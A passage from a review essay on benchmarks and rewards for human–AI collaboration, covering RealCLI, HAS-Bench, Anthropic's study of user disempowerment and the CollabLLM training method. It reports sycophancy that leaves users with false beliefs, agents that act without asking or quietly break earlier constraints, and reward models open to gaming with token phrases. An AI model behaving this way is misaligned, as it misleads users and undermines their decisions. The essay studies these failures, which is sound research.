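where $p_u$ is participant $u$'s share of the initiatives and $n$ is the number of participants. If a user and an agent each take half of the initiatives, $H$ is 1. If the agent takes nine out of ten, $H$ is about 0.47. The measure is only loosely related to agency, because it doesn't consider what the initiatives were about. A researcher who keeps starting exchanges about formatting can bring $H$ up to 1 while the assistant chooses the argument.

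Kotalwar and colleagues used the environment to test whether more collaborators help. On 38 data-analysis tasks from archaeology, an agent working alone scored 0.71 out of 1. With two collaborators, both simulated by a language model, the score fell to 0.63 despite the extra messages. The score rose by 0.13 when the team first agreed who knew what and who had to approve which actions. No people took part, so this is evidence about coordination between copies of a model, but it illustrates that more interaction can make the product worse.

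*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets the same task run at any of five levels of human authority, from full automation to a human who directs everything. Its tasks include airline bookings, coding and bargaining. The benchmark scores the result along with process measures such as the quality of the agent's questions, its use of feedback and the amount of interaction required. In one example, a passenger wants to move to the cheapest economy flights a day later. The fully automated agent rebooks without asking and leaves the passenger in business class. As an equal partner, the agent asks about the cabin, gets authorisation for the change and books the right flights. When the human leads, the booking is also correct but takes 50% more turns.

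Across five models, equal partnership rescued up to 65.4% of the tasks that failed under full automation and raised task scores by up to 36.7 points. Giving the human more authority than that brought smaller gains and sometimes losses. An outcome-only reward would favour asking about the cabin but not count the extra turns, as with the questions in Zhou and colleagues' programming task.

### RealCLI: task success multiplied by collaboration

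The benchmark that most directly combines the two is by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RealCLI*. It contains 101 tasks for agents that operate a computer by typing commands. In one mode the agent gets the full specification at the start. In the other, a scripted user reveals it gradually, and along the way changes a requirement, say, or asks the agent to package up sensitive files. Checklists then score how the agent dealt with each situation, under five headings: understandability, steerability, observation and recovery, trust calibration, and safety. The joint score is

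$$J = R \times S$$

where $R$ is the share of tasks the agent completes with the scripted user and $S$ is the average of the five collaboration scores. The table gives results for some of the eleven models, each running inside a *harness*, the software that connects a model to the computer.

| Model | Harness | Task success $R$ (%) | Collaboration $S$ (%) | Joint score $J$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
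| Claude Opus 5 | Terminus-2 | 62.4 | 60.2 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Codex | 61.2 | 57.5 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Code | 57.4 | 53.5 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Codex | 62.4 | 43.1 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Terminus-2 | 54.5 | 14.6 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 49.5 | 17.1 | 8.5 |

The highest joint score in the test was 37.6%. Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could each complete 62.4% of the tasks, but their joint scores at that level differed by more than ten points.

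DeepSeek's three rows are a reason not to treat $S$ as a fixed trait of a model. Changing the harness lowered its collaboration score from 53.5% to 14.6%, while its task success hardly changed. Some of this drop may come from the scoring rule. An agent passes a situation only if it meets every item on the checklist, and it gets credit for a type of situation only if it passes at least 75% of the time. A slip from 76% to 74% therefore loses the agent all credit for that type.

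Multiplication also gives only limited protection. An agent can't make up for a collaboration score of zero by completing more tasks, but $S$ is a simple average of the five headings, so an agent can partly make up for a zero under one heading with its scores under the others. In the Codex harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's 48 for understandability partly made up for its 0 for safety.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also report that 91.0% of the runs that completed the task failed at least one collaboration check. Because each task has six planned situations, even an agent that passed each one two times out of three, independently, would fail at least one in $1 - (2/3)^6 \approx 91\%$ of runs. The separate pass rates are more informative. Agents followed 98.8% of successive changes to the requirements, but they kept to earlier constraints only 54.4% of the time and handled conflicting instructions well only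 29.3% of the time. In 53.3% of the cases where a constraint got lost and the final product broke it, the agent had still passed every applicable check on its communication. An agent can acknowledge an instruction well and still not carry it out, so rewarding only the conversation would be as incomplete as rewarding only the product.

In RealCLI, user involvement made little difference to average task success. Across the eleven models in the Claude Code harness, agents completed 46.8% of tasks with the scripted user and 47.4% without. User involvement produced large gains in HAS-Bench, probably because the automated airline agent didn't know which cabin the passenger wanted, whereas RealCLI's autonomous agents had the complete specification from the start. When a user has already supplied everything the agent needs, an outcome-only reward gives the agent little reason to keep them informed.

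### Scoring support for the user's agency

*HumanAgencyBench*, by Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), measures how well assistants support users' agency. A language model grades their replies to simulated requests on six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding the manipulation of values, correcting misinformation, deferring important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries. Models at the time showed low to moderate support for agency, and more capable models were not consistently more supportive. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a single average would have hidden their main weakness.

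Because this benchmark grades individual replies, it has the same limits as a next-turn reward. A reply can leave a decision to the user without giving them what they need to make it, and this would show only in later turns.

*Completion ≠ Collaboration* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators ask how much more useful an agent becomes as the user puts in more effort. *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent* (Li and Nakahara, 2026) turns a similar idea into a measurement. An agent proposes ways to chart factory data, an analyst accepts, rejects or changes them, and the log shows how much each intervention improved the best chart so far. With a simulated analyst, nearly all the improvement came in the first eight interventions. Developers could use results like this to judge when further questions stop being worth the user's time, if real analysts behave similarly, but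 Li and Nakahara haven't tested that.

### What professionals do with an agent's work

The benchmarks with scripted or simulated users can't show what happens to the output after it leaves the chat. For *Kolab*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded 115 hours of screen activity from 50 professionals in 40 occupations as they worked on problems from their own jobs, mostly with Claude. Annotators labelled 692 decisions about what to do with an agent's output. People adopted the output unchanged in 65.9% of cases, modified it in 19.1% and rejected it in 15.0%. Legal professionals modified it in 41% of cases, about twice the rate in any other field.

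Many of these decisions did not appear in the conversation. For example, an architect asked Claude for a floor plan and then rebuilt its walls in a separate design program, keeping the zoning and correcting the lobby. A reward computed from the chat would not have reflected the correction.

Hayati and colleagues then tested whether current models could predict these decisions from the recording up to the moment the agent delivered its output. They scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Always guessing "adopt" scores 0.27. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.49, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.51 on about half the cases. The models were worst at predicting rejection, and Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted adoption for 71% of the outputs that people rejected.

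Models were no better at judging how satisfied people were. More than half of the satisfaction ratings were 5 out of 5, and no model's predictions were closer on average than guessing 5 every time. GPT-6 Astra could partly rank the sessions (a correlation of 0.38 with people's ratings), while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave nearly the same prediction for sessions rated 1 as for sessions rated 5. Hayati and colleagues had hoped that such predictions could serve as a reward when real feedback is too expensive, but at present that reward would mostly reinforce the model's overly optimistic predictions.

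### Effort when the agent works for hours

Counting tokens makes sense when the user reads each reply, but less so when an agent takes a short brief, works for three hours and returns a finished program. Suppose the brief is 300 tokens and the agent's closing message is 400. Imai and colleagues' formula gives 500. If the agent's 200,000-token working log counts too, the formula gives over 100,000, though the user may never open the log. Neither number is a good guide to the hour the user then spends checking the program. Imai and colleagues list the effort of checking whether an answer is correct among the things their measure leaves out.

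Elapsed time has problems too. Developers in METR's second trial often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running, and struggled to say how long the original task had taken them. The later pilot avoids this by measuring active human time, which leaves out the waiting. But this measure treats all active minutes alike, and switching between jobs may itself be a burden. In Kolab, people were somewhat less satisfied with sessions in which they and the agent worked in parallel more often (a correlation of −0.24).

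Checking is still necessary. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. The person who does the checking may not be the user. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents raised coding productivity, but code reviews took longer, involved more comments and more often led to revisions. Much of the gain therefore didn't reach the firms' software output. A score based on the user's conversation would include the programmer's time savings but not the extra time a colleague spent on review.

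A better measure would add up the minutes that everyone spends on briefing, reviewing and repairing. But training an agent simply to reduce that total would be dangerous, because users can also save time by checking less. In a small example from Li and Nakahara's simulation, the agent's tidy charts raised the simulated analyst's opinion of them, so the analyst stopped looking too soon. Analysts who already knew at least half of the important variables did better alone. Li and Nakahara therefore count interventions and also measure *appropriate reliance*, recording separately how often the analyst accepts bad proposals and rejects good ones. An agent that saved review time by making people careless would have a low intervention count but score badly on reliance.

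Effort early on can also save work later. When the agent in the simulation stored the analyst's earlier judgements, the number of interventions needed to reach a set standard fell from 2.18 in the first session to 0.70 in the fifth. Without that memory, it rose from 1.95 to 2.47. A penalty on interventions in the first session would discourage the exchanges that saved work in the next four.

### Values that no benchmark measures

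Of the four process values, time gets the most attention, measured in tokens, turns or interventions. Agency comes next. RealCLI checks whether the scripted user can redirect the agent and whether the agent asks before doing something risky, and HAS-Bench scores how well the agent handles requests for approval. Both benchmarks measure the user's opportunities to decide. These matter, but they don't guarantee a say in the result, because a user can approve every request without reading it. Li and Nakahara leave the user's sense of agency to a questionnaire, which their simulated analyst couldn't fill in.

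None of these benchmarks measures the user's understanding. RealCLI's misleadingly named "understandability" score grades whether the agent makes its plans and progress clear, and the user is a script with nothing to learn. HumanAgencyBench grades whether a reply encourages learning, but neither benchmark tests a person afterwards without the assistant's help.

These measures also leave out authorship, or how much of the work was the person's own. Kolab's labels come closest, since they record whether a person changed the agent's output, but Hayati and colleagues use them to test how well models predict people, not to score authorship. The label for adopting the output is ambiguous anyway, because it covers both a music producer who knew exactly what kind of track to ask for and someone who took whatever came back.

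### Is good collaboration too subjective to score?

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that evaluators can break collaboration down into observable behaviour, such as how often the team catches errors, and can use validated psychological questionnaires for experiences like mental workload and trust. They are responding to the objection that good collaboration, unlike accuracy, is a matter of taste, so any score for it just imposes the benchmark designer's preferences. Combining behavioural measures and questionnaires with task results gives a fuller picture than any of them alone.

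This answers the measurement part of the objection. Whether an agent kept to a constraint is hardly more subjective than whether its code runs. The choice of weights is harder to defend as objective. RealCLI weights its five headings equally, though nothing in the data requires that. In Li and Nakahara's simulation, the team beat both the analyst alone and the agent alone in about 35% of the settings they tried. When they gave more weight to chart readability, the share rose to 67%. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the weights should depend on the kind of work. They would emphasise ease of revision when an AI drafts a document for someone to edit, and the ability to override bad advice when it recommends a decision. That is sensible, but people doing the same kind of work can also want different weights. RealCLI also reports the separate scores, which at least lets each person apply their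 own weights.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose an experiment that would fill one of the gaps. Programmers would fix real problems from open-source projects, either alone or with an AI, and the evaluators would also run the AI by itself. The evaluators would record the quality of the fixes, the time taken and how often the programmers were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. They would also test the programmers without AI on a separate set of problems before and after the session, which would make understanding part of the benchmark. This would be slower and more expensive than using a scripted user, and Kulveit and colleagues would reserve such tests mainly for systems close to release, using simulated people for quick screening. They add that anyone who wants to train on measures taken from logs should first establish that each one measures what it is supposed to. This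 has not yet been established for probing rates, initiative entropy or checklist scores with real users.

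## Real-world use and surveys of users

Logs of ordinary conversations show what people ask an assistant for when no researcher has set them a task. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million such conversations, randomly sampled from consumer use of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They wanted to know how often an assistant might leave people with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that aren't really their own. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

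### Disempowerment and the potential for it

They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect what they value, or their actions go against their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince this person that the forest is scrubland, or gradually pressure them into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about. It could also draft a public comment that misstates their position, and they might submit it because they are short of time.

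Disempowerment is not quite the same as losing agency, since someone can make every decision in a conversation and still base those decisions on a false belief. Losing a skill isn't disempowering by itself either, as when a person can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS.

Transcripts rarely show a person's deeper values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare it to a visit to the doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes what the patient believes about the illness. This creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest.

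A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical work. That left 110,233, which a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated from "none" to "severe" for each of three types of potential. For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild and confirming a delusion is severe. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the transcripts. The approximate rates, including figures from Anthropic's summary of the study, were:

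| Type of potential | What the model looked for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms or supplies false claims | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user hands moral judgments to the assistant | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

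Action distortion is the most common type at the mild and moderate levels and the least common at the severe level. This is partly because "severe" on this scale means that the user outsources many decisions across different areas of life. Someone who hands over one big decision in each of twenty conversations might never reach that level, because the study rated each conversation separately.

The severe rates are also less certain than the sample size suggests. Sharma and colleagues checked the model's ratings against human labels on 50 conversations. The model chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That agreement is decent, but 50 conversations are too few to establish how often the model raises false alarms. If the true rate is 1 in 1,300, even rare false alarms could make up much of the total. The first filter erred in the other direction, removing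 about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues present their results as a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

The differences between topics are large enough to hold even if the estimates contain considerable error. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use. A developer who studied only coding sessions would therefore see very few such conversations.

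In most of the flagged conversations, users themselves asked Claude whether they were wrong, whether a partner was manipulative, or exactly what to write, and they usually accepted the answer. False beliefs came mainly from *sycophancy*, where an assistant agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy, and only rarely from facts Claude made up.

### What happens after the chat

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had led to actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users regretted something they had done on Claude's advice. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

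These figures include only people who returned to the same conversation and wrote about what had happened. Someone who regrets the message a month later, or never connects it with Claude, isn't counted. The grant applicant's conversation ends when the application is ready, so a log can't show how the interview went.

Logs also cannot establish cause. Disempowerment potential was more common when users were vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude or dependent on it. The assistant's replies may have made matters worse for these people, or people in a crisis may look for someone to agree with them and would have ended the relationship anyway. Researchers could test these explanations by randomly assigning users to assistants that differ in how readily they pass judgment, then contacting everyone some weeks later.

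### A rise over time

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period, so the researchers studied the longer trend in 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply after May 2025. Personal topics also became more common, but the rates rose within those topics too, so the shift in topics can't fully explain the increase.

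The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months. A change in the model's behaviour alone would probably have produced a sudden jump. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude. Better models may also have given people fewer basic failures to complain about, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of the rated ones. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the trend to any one cause.

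### Users approve of these conversations

Users gave a thumbs up to 79.8% of all rated conversations. For each of the three types, the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential.

This matters because the obvious way to repair an outcome-only reward is to add the user's rating to it. Suppose the grant applicant asks for help with a co-applicant who has missed two deadlines. In one conversation, the assistant declares the colleague unreliable and writes an email removing them from the project. In the other, it asks what the researcher knows about the delays and what they want from the partnership, and then helps with an email. Say both emails are equally well written, with a quality $Q$ of 0.8, and that the average approval $A$ is 0.85 for the first conversation and 0.80 for the second. If the reward is

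$$R = Q + A$$

the first gets 1.65 and the second 1.60. An outcome-only reward would be indifferent between the two conversations, but this reward favours the one in which the assistant made the judgment. Increasing the weight on $A$ only makes this worse.

Ratings are still useful for faults that people notice at the time, such as an email in the wrong tone. They fail when the user likes what causes the harm or can't see the harm yet. Similarly, the session ratings that Imai and colleagues collected mostly did not reflect the effort a task had taken.

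The evidence for higher approval has some weaknesses. People who click the rating buttons aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply to the same question. The comparison also used a single average for the whole period, even though the share of thumbs up rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later. Disempowerment potential was rising too, so flagged conversations would look more popular simply because they were more recent. If all of them came from June 2025 or later, this alone would put them about three percentage points above the average. The finding held across topics, but Sharma and colleagues don't report whether it held within each month.

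Approval fell below average in conversations where users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgments. Anthropic's summary calls this a reversal, but it follows partly from how the study identified such cases. A conversation counted as actualized action distortion only if the user expressed regret and blamed Claude's influence, and such users are unlikely to click the thumbs up. Users who had acted on false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, which is more telling. Waiting until people have acted therefore doesn't guarantee a better signal, because some of them still don't know anything is wrong.

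### Preference models

Developers usually train on a reward model, also called a *preference model*, instead of directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and checked which replies the preference model scored highest. This method, called *best-of-N sampling*, approximates what training on the model would encourage, because picking the best from a larger set of replies selects more strongly for a high score.

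More pressure barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The preference model was therefore better than the raw approval ratings suggest, but it did not reliably steer the assistant away from such replies and sometimes chose one over a better reply. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

Sharma and colleagues suggest building preference models that include empowerment, but their own grader sometimes classified two replies with identical advice differently because one of them added a phrase like "but you know best". An assistant trained on that grader could learn to add such phrases without otherwise changing its replies.

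### Endoscopists with and without AI

Some workplaces record how well people perform when the AI is off, which chat logs can't show. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used such records from four Polish clinics in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and the AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. The study bears on reliance, not on how to train a chatbot, because this AI isn't a conversational assistant.

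The clinics introduced the AI in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

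The study had no comparison group of clinics that never adopted AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that a general trend, the season or a different mix of patients could also explain the fall in the detection rate. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect. However, the reason for the examination was missing from the records in 37% of cases, and the likelihood of an adenoma can vary greatly with that reason. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), though they were too rare for a precise comparison.

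A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but the trial found no sign of lasting improvement after adjusting for differences between doctors.

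The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. The Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it. Pedersen and colleagues counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so they would have missed a decline in finding smaller ones, which the Polish study counted if they were adenomas. Beginners may be a different case. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better, though the study included only six endoscopists. The Polish result is a good reason to keep measuring doctors' performance without AI, but it doesn't establish that AI made the doctors in that study worse.

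### Confidence and critical thinking at work

Office work has no equivalent of the adenoma detection rate, so researchers have mostly asked people about their own thinking. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used tools like ChatGPT at least weekly, and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with these tools. THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that people with more confidence in the AI applied less critical thinking to its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills applied more, checking and reworking what the AI gave them.

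This could reflect either complacency or justified trust in AI, and the survey can't show which. Someone who has checked an assistant's summaries fifty times and found no mistakes has good reason to check the next one less thoroughly. Microsoft Research, where several of the researchers work, also reports that people reviewed output less critically when they saw a task as low-stakes than when the stakes were higher. That seems sensible, provided they judge the stakes correctly.

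The survey relies on people's memory of their own thinking, so it may miss those who stopped thinking critically without noticing. It also can't show whether putting less effort into one task weakens a person's ability on the next. That would take an unaided test, like those in the randomised trials of students and programmers.

### What users say they want

The largest study of users' wishes is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. Over one week in December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears for AI. Claude then labeled each person's answers with one main hope and every concern they had raised.

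The most common hope, at 18.8%, was to do better work by leaving routine tasks to AI. Another 11.1% mainly wanted free time, and 8.4% mainly wanted to learn. These figures understate how many people care about each, because each participant was counted under only one main hope. Across the whole interview, half of the participants mentioned saving time as a benefit and a third mentioned learning.

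Users' first answers were often incomplete. Many began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what it would make possible, they turned to things like evenings with their family. A developer who stopped at the first answer might have built an assistant that writes emails faster, without checking whether it gave users more time with their families. About 18% of users raised the worry that the time savings were illusory, because they had to check the output or because employers came to expect more.

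As for control, 21.9% were concerned about human autonomy and agency. This category covers not only having a say in one's own tasks but also AI making decisions without oversight and people being forced to use AI. Another 16.3% feared that relying on AI would weaken their thinking. One student in South Korea had earned excellent grades with AI's answers but felt guilty for memorising them instead of learning.

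When Anthropic looked at the whole interview, it found that about half of the people who raised the loss of thinking skills had seen it themselves, and the rest were anticipating it. Teachers reported seeing it more often than students did (24% compared with 16%). Perhaps teachers notice a decline that students miss, or they blame AI for weak work that has other causes. Scientific American cites a 2026 survey of American health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

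Anthropic's participants were all active users of its product, so the study leaves out people who tried AI and stopped using it. The interviewer also asked about hopes first, which may have made the answers more positive. The study is good evidence that many users want speed, learning and control at once, but poor evidence of how much of one they would trade for another.

### Whose judgment should count?

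If approval at the time can mislead, a developer needs another way to tell whether a conversation served the user. One option is to rely on what the user thinks after reflecting on it. Another is to use an outside standard of autonomy, such as the severity scale that Sharma and colleagues gave their rating model.

Critics can reasonably call an outside standard paternalistic. Adults often delegate decisions, and a developer who trains an assistant to resist this imposes an ideal of self-reliance that the user may not share. In the 81,000 interviews, 11.7% of people complained that AI was too restricted, including through paternalistic filtering. Almost as many (10.8%) complained that it was too agreeable, so making every assistant more cautious would help some users and make things worse for others.

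One of Sharma and colleagues' examples supports the critics. An overwhelmed user has a report due at five, hasn't eaten by one o'clock, and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells them to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice at greater length and ends by asking what sounds more doable. Sharma and colleagues classify the first reply as disempowering, but the preference model scores it far higher (0.84 compared with −0.14). The higher score seems right, because when to eat lunch hardly involves the user's deep values, and handing the decision back doesn't much help someone who has just said they can't think straight.

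Sharma and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They count deference as disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs or to judgments and actions that don't fit the person's own values. They also hold that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its values for theirs, even with good intentions. This applies to paternalism too, since an assistant that withholds a direct answer to preserve the user's independence is also acting on a value the user may not hold. Their grader allows the assistant to ask whether the person wants an opinion or help thinking the matter through. The user can then choose to delegate, though this adds a question to the conversation.

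A stronger reply to the charge of paternalism is that some users object afterwards. When a user writes that they should have listened to their own intuition, the developer can see that something went wrong without a theory of autonomy. But users' later judgments can also be flawed. A person may regret a message because it led to a quarrel, when they would have thought the same message was fine if it had been well received. The assistant may also have changed the values by which the person now judges it, as with Alice, who no longer wanted to eat healthily.

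Users' later judgment is least useful for false beliefs, because people who still hold them see nothing to regret. An outside standard is easiest to defend for these beliefs, since whether a neighbour is spying on someone through the television doesn't depend on what that person values. It is also necessary when someone else bears the consequences. A doctor might be content to lose some skill at finding adenomas, but the patient would have good reason to object.

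For decisions about a person's own relationships or career, the user's considered view is a better guide than a developer's. Companies may also lack the public's permission to set the standard themselves. In a 2026 survey by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on longer-term outcomes and having assistants check in with users occasionally. A developer could, for instance, ask the grant applicant about the conversation again after the interview, when the applicant would know whether they could explain the control group. Many people wouldn't answer, and those who did might be the most pleased or the most annoyed.

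## Training with simulated users: rewards that count the user's effort

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of conversations, so asking people weeks later whether a conversation served them is too slow. Researchers who want a reward to cover more than the final product have therefore mostly trained assistants with simulated users. A developer can run a simulated conversation to its end as often as necessary and count everything the user had to read and write.

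### CollabLLM: scoring a reply by what follows it

CollabLLM, the training method that Wu and colleagues developed at Stanford and Microsoft, scores each reply by the conversations it leads to. Suppose the researcher has just asked for a grant application, and the assistant could answer with a full draft or with two questions. For each possible reply, the assistant and a simulated user with a hidden goal continue the conversation for a few turns, and they do this several times. The reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

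$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\left[R^*(\text{history} + m + \text{future})\right]$$

Here $m$ is the reply and $R^*$ is the score of a whole conversation. Training makes replies with a high average score more likely. Simulating every conversation to its end would take too much compute, so Wu and colleagues look only a fixed number of turns ahead. They found that two turns gave a good balance between results and compute.

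The score of a conversation has three parts:

$$R^* = S - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + I$$

$S$ scores the final product against a reference solution. The middle term subtracts $\lambda$ for each token the user reads or writes, with the total capped at 1. $I$ is an AI judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how interactive the conversation was.

In the grant example, the drafting conversation used 15,500 tokens and the questioning conversation used 7,000. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1/10,000, both applications score 0.8, and the judge rates interactivity at 0.4 for the drafting conversation and 0.9 for the questioning conversation. The drafting conversation then gets $0.8 - 1 + 0.4 = 0.2$ and the questioning conversation gets $0.8 - 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.0$. An outcome-only reward would score them equally.

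The cap on the token penalty keeps it from outweighing the other terms, but once the drafting conversation reaches the cap, a fourth and fifth long draft would not increase the penalty. Because the terms have equal weight, a conversation can lose 0.3 on the quality of the product and make up for it if the judge rates it 0.3 higher on interactivity. An assistant can also be interactive without giving the user agency, since it can ask lively questions and make little use of the answers.

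Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to write documents, write code and solve mathematics problems with a simulated user. They compared it with the same model instructed to ask questions. The trained version that did best on most measures raised the similarity of documents to a reference from 35.0 to 36.8, the pass rate for code from 11.0% to 13.0%, and accuracy in mathematics from 12.5% to 16.5%, while producing 8% to 18% less text per conversation. Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% across the tasks, which is correct as a relative figure, but the starting scores were low. They also report a 46.3% improvement in interactivity, which is less surprising because the training reward included a similar score.

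The habit of asking for clarification carried over to a task outside the training data, in which some questions about a passage are ambiguous and others are clear. A version trained only on code asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

### A study with 201 writers

Wu and colleagues tested whether the training helped real people by asking 201 online workers to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person worked with the original model, the model with instructions to ask questions, or the CollabLLM version. People with CollabLLM took 10.4% less time than those with the original model and 15.6% less than those with the instructed model. Everyone had to complete at least eight turns, so nobody could finish early with a good first draft, and much of the time saved probably came from quicker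 turns.

The other headline result is a 17.6% increase in satisfaction. It matches the gap between the share of CollabLLM users who rated their document "very good" (56.9%) and the share of the original model's users who did (39.3%), so it seems to be a difference in percentage points, not a rise in the average rating. In Microsoft's summary of the study, Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM beat the best alternative by 0.12 points for the document and 0.14 for the interaction, on a ten-point scale, and saved users 129 seconds. Saving two minutes on a task of roughly twenty is useful, but the differences in average ratings are tiny.

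One participant liked being made to think of "things you never thought of", but another complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. The token penalty accounts for the length of a repeated question but not for the irritation it causes.

It isn't clear which part of the reward saved the time. Wu and colleagues compared three rewards for the immediate reply with three versions of the full reward, which had a lookahead of one, two or three turns. The full reward generally worked better. In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply contains code with unwanted extra steps, and the other asks about the user's preferences. A final-product score applied immediately gives both replies zero, because the first is wrong and the second contains no code. The question scores much higher once the reward includes later turns.

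However, every forward-looking version also included the token penalty and the interactivity score. The experiment is good evidence against next-turn rewards, but it provides little evidence about outcome-only rewards because no forward-looking version scored the final product alone.

### Training with and without an effort penalty

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*. Their assistant writes a draft privately and predicts how the user would reply. If the predicted reply is a complaint, it revises the draft, up to three times before showing anything. It can also ask a question or submit the last draft the user saw. After each training conversation, the simulated user also replies to the discarded drafts, and the assistant learns to predict replies from these examples.

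The reward is the task score, between 0 and 1, minus 0.01 times an effort cost:

$$C = 0.5\,\frac{n}{N} + 0.1\min\left(1, \frac{\ell_u}{B_u}\right) + 0.4\min\left(1, \frac{\ell_a}{B_a}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of user turns and $N$ the maximum allowed, $\ell_u$ and $\ell_a$ are the numbers of tokens the user writes and reads, and $B_u$ and $B_a$ are token budgets. Private drafts don't count, because the user never reads them.

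Zeng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with and without the effort penalty, and with and without training on its predictions. The table gives the task score out of 100 and the average number of replies the simulated user wrote after the opening request.

| Prediction training | Effort penalty | Maths: score / replies | Coding: score / replies | Writing: score / replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
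| No | No | 77.2 / 2.42 | 48.1 / 3.29 | 18.1 / 4.79 |
| No | Yes | 77.8 / 2.28 | 47.0 / 2.78 | 18.0 / 4.69 |
| Yes | No | 82.2 / 2.23 | 54.4 / 2.98 | 19.2 / 5.00 |
| Yes | Yes | 79.6 / 2.24 | 51.1 / 2.57 | 19.1 / 3.89 |

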